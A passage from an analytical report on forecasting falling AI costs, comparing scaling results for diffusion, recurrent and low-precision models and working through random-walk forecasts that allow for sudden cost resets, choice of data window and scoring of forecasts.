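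Wang and colleagues started at 17.8 and reached 3.0. The first part of that fall, to 12.8, came from scoring the models differently, without changing them. Earlier studies had scored a diffusion model with an upper limit on its loss, averaged over random orders of filling in the tokens. Wang and colleagues calculated the exact loss for the order the model would really use. The rest of the fall came from working in blocks, the encoder–decoder design and making the blocks smaller.

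| Diffusion design | Compute needed at 10^20 FLOP, relative to autoregressive | Exponent | Crossing if the floor is zero (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage at once | 12.8× | 0.0659 | 10^37 |
| Blocks of 4 | 4.1× | 0.0655 | 10^30 |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 16 | 6.3× | 0.0634 | 10^50 |
| Encoder–decoder, blocks of 4 | 3.0× | 0.0627 | 10^51 |

The diffusion design closest to the autoregressive model today has the most distant crossing. This is probably due more to the method of extrapolation than to diffusion itself, since the exponents are so close together and each configuration ran with only one random seed. The crossings also hold only if both recipes stay the same. One round of redesign cut the gap by a factor of four, while at the slopes measured so far, scaling alone would take many orders of magnitude more compute to do the same. If diffusion models do overtake autoregressive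 ones, better recipes are the more likely cause, and scaling laws for the current recipes can't predict when those will arrive.

Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues are more optimistic in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025). They tuned the batch size and learning rate at each scale, which the other two studies did not, and trained a 10-billion-parameter model with 10^22 FLOP. Its loss followed the trend they had predicted from runs up to 50 times smaller. They suggest that diffusion models could match autoregressive ones at large scale. However, they acknowledge that their loss values are not directly comparable with autoregressive ones, so the result supports the slope of the diffusion curve but doesn't show where it would cross the autoregressive curve.

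Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which diffusion models eventually overtook autoregressive models when training repeated the same limited text many times. A forecaster who thinks developers will run short of text before chips should give diffusion better odds than the compute figures alone would support.

Loss may also be the wrong thing to compare. Sahoo and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same 2.1 trillion tokens. After further training on mathematics, the diffusion model from the family that needed 23 times the compute solved 65.8% of GSM8K problems, and the autoregressive model solved 62.9%. But the autoregressive model scored higher on all six tests of general knowledge and reading, often by a wide margin. The diffusion model was also no faster on GSM8K, because it produced its answers one token at a time.

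Generation speed could affect the price of an answer more than training cost does. Open-weight diffusion models reportedly generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar accuracy. Suppose an autoregressive model costs $50 million to train and one cent per answer, while a diffusion model costs six times as much to train and 0.4 cents per answer. The diffusion model would recover the extra $250 million after about 42 billion answers, which would take 14 months at 100 million answers a day. That is a long time for a model to stay in use, but a busier service would recover the money sooner. The cost of answers could therefore reset while diffusion models still need much more compute to train.

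### Recurrent models and low-precision training

The xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, can process a whole passage in parallel during training. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a standard transformer in 672 training runs, from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute throughout that range, so the two curves don't cross there either. An analyst who had dismissed all recurrent networks because of the old LSTM's shallow slope would have wrongly generalized from one design.

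The advantage comes from long texts. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work, while the xLSTM's work doubles. This leaves more compute for the rest of the model. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM for a given budget has more parameters than the best transformer, and that the best transformer gets much smaller as texts get longer. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the xLSTM took 30% to 50% less time to begin its answer than a transformer of the same size. With short prompts, the two took about the same time.

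These results cover much more compute than most architecture comparisons, but they call for caution. The transformer is a dense design in the style of Llama 2, without mixture-of-experts layers or the more efficient forms of attention that developers now use. The study measured loss and speed but did not test the models on practical tasks. Several of its researchers also work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM. A forecast depends on how the xLSTM compares with the best current transformer recipe, but Beck and colleagues leave mixture-of-experts models and hybrids of the xLSTM with attention to future work.

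Low-precision training is a more predictable kind of change. It stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, which lets chips work faster. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fitted a law to 465 training runs and found that lowering precision has an effect like reducing the number of parameters. When they let precision vary along with model size and data, the best precision was around 7 to 8 bits, regardless of the compute budget.

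If that is right, low precision gives one-time reductions in cost rather than a faster rate of decline. If a chip does twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves, then going from 16 bits to 8 can at most halve the cost of training, and going on to 4 can at most halve it again. A forecaster can therefore calculate the maximum saving in advance. A count of FLOP would miss the saving, because the number of operations stays the same while each one gets cheaper. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic in 2024, so current costs already include part of the saving.

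The optimum of 7 to 8 bits is less certain than the limit. In 2025 Nvidia reported that a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens with 4-bit arithmetic scored nearly the same on benchmarks as one trained with 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's number format rescales small groups of values separately, which preserves more information than a plain 4-bit format. The optimum thus seems to depend on the training recipe, much as the 16-fold gap for diffusion models did.

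## Building a forecast that allows for resets

Scaling experiments can identify a method that might take over, but they seldom show when it will. A cost forecast therefore has to cover futures both with and without a reset. The simplest approach is to extend the past trend with a realistic error range, estimate how much of that range already comes from past resets, and add only the effect of resets that the range doesn't already include.

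### The no-reset forecast

The method that Lafond and colleagues tested works with yearly changes in cost. Let y be the natural logarithm of cost, and suppose that

change in y over a year = μ + noise

where μ is the average yearly change and the noise has a standard deviation of s. Lafond and colleagues actually make the change in cost depend on the growth of experience, but when experience grows steadily this reduces to the equation above, by Sahal's identity.

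In this equation, called a random walk with drift, each year's surprise permanently changes the level of cost. If a new method halves the cost this year, next year's forecast starts from the halved cost. A straight line fitted through all the past costs need not pass through the latest one. Nagy and colleagues fitted such lines, and their forecast for solar electricity began with a sharp drop from the last observed cost to the trend line. After a reset, the random walk is safer because it at least starts at the right level.

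The forecast for t years ahead is the latest log cost plus t times the average of the last m yearly changes. The variance of its error is

s²(t + t²/m)

The first term comes from surprises that add up over the forecast period. The second comes from estimating μ from only m changes. When m is five, the second term is as large as the first by the fifth year.

The average change depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the costs between them cancel out. An unusual latest price therefore distorts both the forecast's starting point and its slope. If the latest price is a promotional one at half of what the seller can sustain, and m is 5, the three-year forecast will be too low by a factor of three.

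### How well the ranges held

To test the method, Lafond and colleagues made hindcasts for 51 technologies. At each date in the past, they used six years of data, which give five yearly changes, to forecast costs for every later year up to 20 years ahead. They used the actual figures for later production, so the test covers only the link between experience and cost. The spread of the errors agreed reasonably well with the formula once they allowed for surprises that partly carry over from one year to the next.

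Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran the same kind of test using time alone, with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. The actual squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicted. If the errors were normally distributed, a range meant to contain 95% of outcomes would have contained about 83%. A stronger allowance for carry-over made the predicted errors match the actual ones, but Farmer and Lafond had chosen its strength to produce that match, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

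Some of these technologies had clear breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks, so the forecast errors include the effects of the breaks, and the forecasts were still useful. A measured trend and its noise therefore already reflect many process changes.

The tests probably include too few disruptive changes, though. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, which rose in cost by about 14% a year. A forecaster halfway through the record would not have known which ones to drop. Lafond and colleagues also left out DNA sequencing, which had an unusually clear reset, because they had no production data for it. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit of output served the same function throughout the record.

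The errors have no consistent direction that a forecaster could correct for. In Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison for six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than either expert judgement or trend models predicted.

Nagy and colleagues compared equations for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies and found that more complicated equations did not help much. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between equations. One equation that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison. A reset model also adds parameters, so it too could fit past data well and forecast badly.

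### An illustrative AI forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a fixed AI capability has fallen threefold a year, with yearly noise of 0.5 in natural logs, and that the record contains five yearly changes. Noise of 0.5 means that the change in cost is within a factor of 1.65 of the trend in about two years out of three.

The median forecast is a 27-fold fall in cost over three years. The error variance is 0.25 × (3 + 9/5) = 1.2, so the standard deviation is about 1.1. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or a factor of 8.6, which gives a fall of 3-fold to 230-fold.

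Even this range is probably too narrow, because it treats s as known when the forecaster has estimated it from five changes. The usual correction is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which has wider tails. The range then becomes 1.3-fold to 570-fold. Noise of 0.5 may also be too low, because Farmer and Lafond found that the costs of faster-improving technologies were noisier. Their two fitted lines give noise of about 0.54 and 0.85 for a threefold yearly fall. Both values are extrapolations, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, improved only about 2.3-fold a year. With noise of 0.85, the 95% range runs from a rise in cost of almost half to a fall of about 1,000-fold.

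For a budget, the average cost matters more than the median. The average is higher because a cost can exceed the median by far more dollars than it can fall below it. With a variance of 1.2, the average is the median times e^0.6, or about 1.8. The buyer should therefore plan on paying about a fifteenth of today's cost, even though the median is a twenty-seventh.

### Adding resets that arrive at random

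Suppose that resets arrive at random at an average rate of 0.2 a year and that each one immediately cuts cost by a factor of five. Over three years, the expected number of resets is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%.

| Resets in three years | Chance | Median fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27× |
| One | 33% | 135× |
| Two | 10% | 675× |
| Three or more | 2% | 3,375× or more |

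Each reset lowers the log of cost by ln 5, or 1.61. The resets therefore add 0.6 × 1.61² = 1.55 to the variance, which brings it to 2.75 and raises the standard deviation from about 1.1 to 1.7.

Combining the rows of the table gives a median cost fall of 60-fold, with a 95% range from 4-fold to 2,800-fold. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty is towards lower costs, because a reset in this model can only make things cheaper. It would be a mistake to widen the range symmetrically around the old median, which would give a range from no fall at all to 700-fold.

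The arrival rate of resets is the weakest input because it is hard to estimate from the cost record. If a forecaster has seen one reset in five years, the 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.005 to 1.1. The chance of at least one reset in the next three years could then be anywhere from under 2% to 96%. Base rates from other technologies can narrow this range, but only if AI resembles them.

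A longer record makes it easier to allow for resets. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) built a formal model that uses the size and spacing of past breaks to estimate the chances of new ones during the forecast period. It forecast interest rates on US Treasury bills better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons. Those rates have a long history with several breaks, whereas most AI price series cover only a few years.

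### Counting past resets twice

Adding resets to a fitted trend is correct only if the trend doesn't already include them. A cost that falls threefold a year falls 243-fold over five years. If one fivefold reset happened in that time, ordinary progress accounts for the remaining 49-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. A forecaster who extends the full threefold trend and then adds resets at a rate of 0.2 a year counts the resets twice. This makes the three-year cost forecast too low by a factor of 2.6, averaged in logs.

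To avoid this, the forecaster can leave the trend alone and add nothing, or take the known resets out, refit the trend and the noise, and then add resets back at the assumed rate. In the last row below, the noise that remains after removing the reset is again 0.5:

| Forecast for three years | Median fall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold trend, no resets added | 27× | 3× to 230× |
| Resets added to the threefold trend | 60× | 4× to 2,800× |
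| Reset removed from the trend, then resets added | 23× | 1.6× to 1,100× |

The middle row is right if the past five years contained no reset; otherwise, the last row is right. A single fivefold drop among five yearly changes would typically produce noise of at least 0.72, so the measured 0.5 suggests that no sudden reset of that size took place. But a reset that spreads through the market over several years raises the trend without adding much noise, so the forecaster also needs to know which methods developers adopted and when.

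The forecaster should also use that technical record to decide which changes to remove. Labeling every unusually large price cut a reset will make the remaining noise too small and the forecast range too narrow.

The medians in the first and last rows are close, so modelling resets separately barely changes the central forecast when the future resembles the past. Modelling them separately is worth the effort when the forecaster has a specific reason to expect more or fewer resets than before, such as a rival method catching up in published experiments.

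### How much history to use

Discarding older data after a suspected reset can make a forecast better or worse, depending on what the reset did. Suppose it was a step that cut cost fivefold last year and left the rate of decline unchanged. A window of five yearly changes treats a fifth of the step as normal yearly progress, which makes the three-year forecast too low by a factor of 2.6. With sixteen changes, the factor is 1.35. A longer window therefore reduces the error here, and removing the step from the data reduces it further.

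If the rate of decline has changed, older data pull the estimate towards the old rate. They also reduce the effect of noise, and Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this benefit can outweigh the bias. For the random walk used here, including the old data improves the forecast if

|Δ| < s · √(1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

where Δ is the difference between the old and new yearly rates in logs, v₁ is the number of yearly changes before the break and v₂ is the number after it. The right-hand side is the standard error of the measured difference between the two rates. With three changes before the break, two after it and noise of 0.5, the limit is 0.46, or a factor of 1.6. If the yearly fall has quickened from 3-fold to 4-fold, a forecaster should still use all five changes, even though the break is real. If it has quickened to 9-fold, the old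 data do more harm than good.

In practice nobody knows Δ. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways to forecast without knowing it, using simulations with 100 to 200 observations. When the break was large, estimating its date and using only later data usually worked well, as did choosing the window that would have forecast recent observations best. Averaging the forecasts from many windows, without dating the break, did better when the break was small. A formula designed to find the ideal amount of pre-break data generally did slightly worse than discarding that data, because the formula relies on poor estimates of the break's size and date.

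For the random walk itself, Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, also found that averaging gave smaller errors than a single window for all but the smallest breaks. Giving older observations steadily less weight can also work, but the result depends heavily on the weights, according to *Forecasting Random Walks Under Drift Instability* (2008), an earlier version of that research.

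Suppose the cost of an AI capability halved every year for five years and then fell fourfold a year for three:

| Window | Measured yearly fall | Three-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Last 3 changes | 4.0× | 64× |
| Last 5 changes | 3.0× | 28× |
| All 8 changes | 2.6× | 17× |
| Average of the three, in logs | 3.2× | 31× |

If the fourfold rate continues, the averaged forecast is wrong by a factor of two. If the old rate returns, cost falls only eightfold, so the averaged forecast is wrong by a factor of four and the three-change forecast by a factor of eight. Averaging is a hedge, and it seems the best default for AI because the record is too short for the more elaborate methods. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they lengthened the window to sixteen changes, the longest they could test properly, which is another reason not to rely on the shortest window.

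### Resets that first raise cost

The random-reset model assumes that a new method is cheaper from its first day. Suppose instead that it starts at twice the old method's cost, and that its cost then falls sixfold a year while the old method's falls threefold. The new method's relative cost halves every year, so it matches the old method after one year and costs a quarter as much after three.

Such a method affects the lowest available price three years from now only if it arrives within the first two years. At 0.2 arrivals a year, the chance of that is 33%, compared with 45% for an arrival at any time in the three years. The effect is also smaller than that of an immediate fivefold price cut, because even a method that arrives tomorrow will be only four times cheaper by the forecast date.

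A buyer who always switches to the newest method faces different outcomes. There is a 55% chance that no new method arrives, a 27% chance that the newest method arrived in the first two years and is cheaper than the old one by the forecast date, and an 18% chance that it arrived in the last year and still costs more. The cost range for this buyer therefore has to extend upwards as well, and a forecaster should state which of the two costs the range describes.

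When the new method makes something possible for the first time, as o3-preview did on ARC-AGI-1, there is no earlier price to compare. The forecast then needs both the probability that a product with that capability will be on sale by the forecast date and a price range if it is. Without the probability, the forecast doesn't cover the case where there is no price because no such product is on sale.

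### Scoring the forecast

A forecast can be scored fairly only if the forecaster fixes the series, the threshold and the date beforehand. "Reasoning will be ten times cheaper" specifies none of these. A checkable forecast would give a range for the lowest cost per question of scoring at least 81% on GPQA Diamond on 1 October 2029, at public list prices and counting all tokens. It would also name the data source and specify whether temporary discounts count. Test organisations often stop running old benchmarks once the best models score near the maximum, so the forecaster should arrange for somebody to run the test on cheap models when the forecast comes due.

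A forecast range also needs a stated probability that the outcome will fall within it. Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They explain that these ranges show expected errors, not confidence limits, so an outcome outside the range would not by itself be evidence against the method.

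Forecasters should publish the no-reset forecast alongside the reset forecast as a benchmark, a use for which Farmer and Lafond offer their trend method. Once the outcome is known, they can compare the probability density that each forecast placed on it. In the AI example, a 27-fold fall in cost would favour the no-reset forecast by 1.5 to 1. A 100-fold fall would favour the reset forecast by only 1.2 to 1, and a 1,000-fold fall would favour it by almost 40 to 1.

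Most single outcomes will therefore be weak evidence of whether the reset model was useful, so a forecaster needs a record of many forecasts. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation, as Lafond and colleagues do, lets the forecaster pool noisy and steady series. But five AI benchmarks are not five independent tests, because one new training method can lower the cost of all of them in the same month.

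Most of the published AI rates in the earlier sections describe the past and don't predict future prices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute came closer by forecasting that training compute would fall 20-fold within a year, with an interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Scoring that forecast would require agreement on which capability levels count and whose estimates of training compute to use. The interval is also so wide that a 3-fold and a 150-fold fall would both count as successes.

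One can still extend an older rate and compare it with a later price, but anyone who chooses the series after seeing the prices can make almost any forecast look good or bad. For example, the price per question on GPQA Diamond fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in 18 months. Appenzeller's tenfold yearly rate would have predicted a fall to about $0.0095, which is 24 times too high. Emberson and Roodman's average of 13-fold a year would also have given a price 16 times too high, even though they estimated it later and from data that include this example. They had picked out the example because the fall was so striking.
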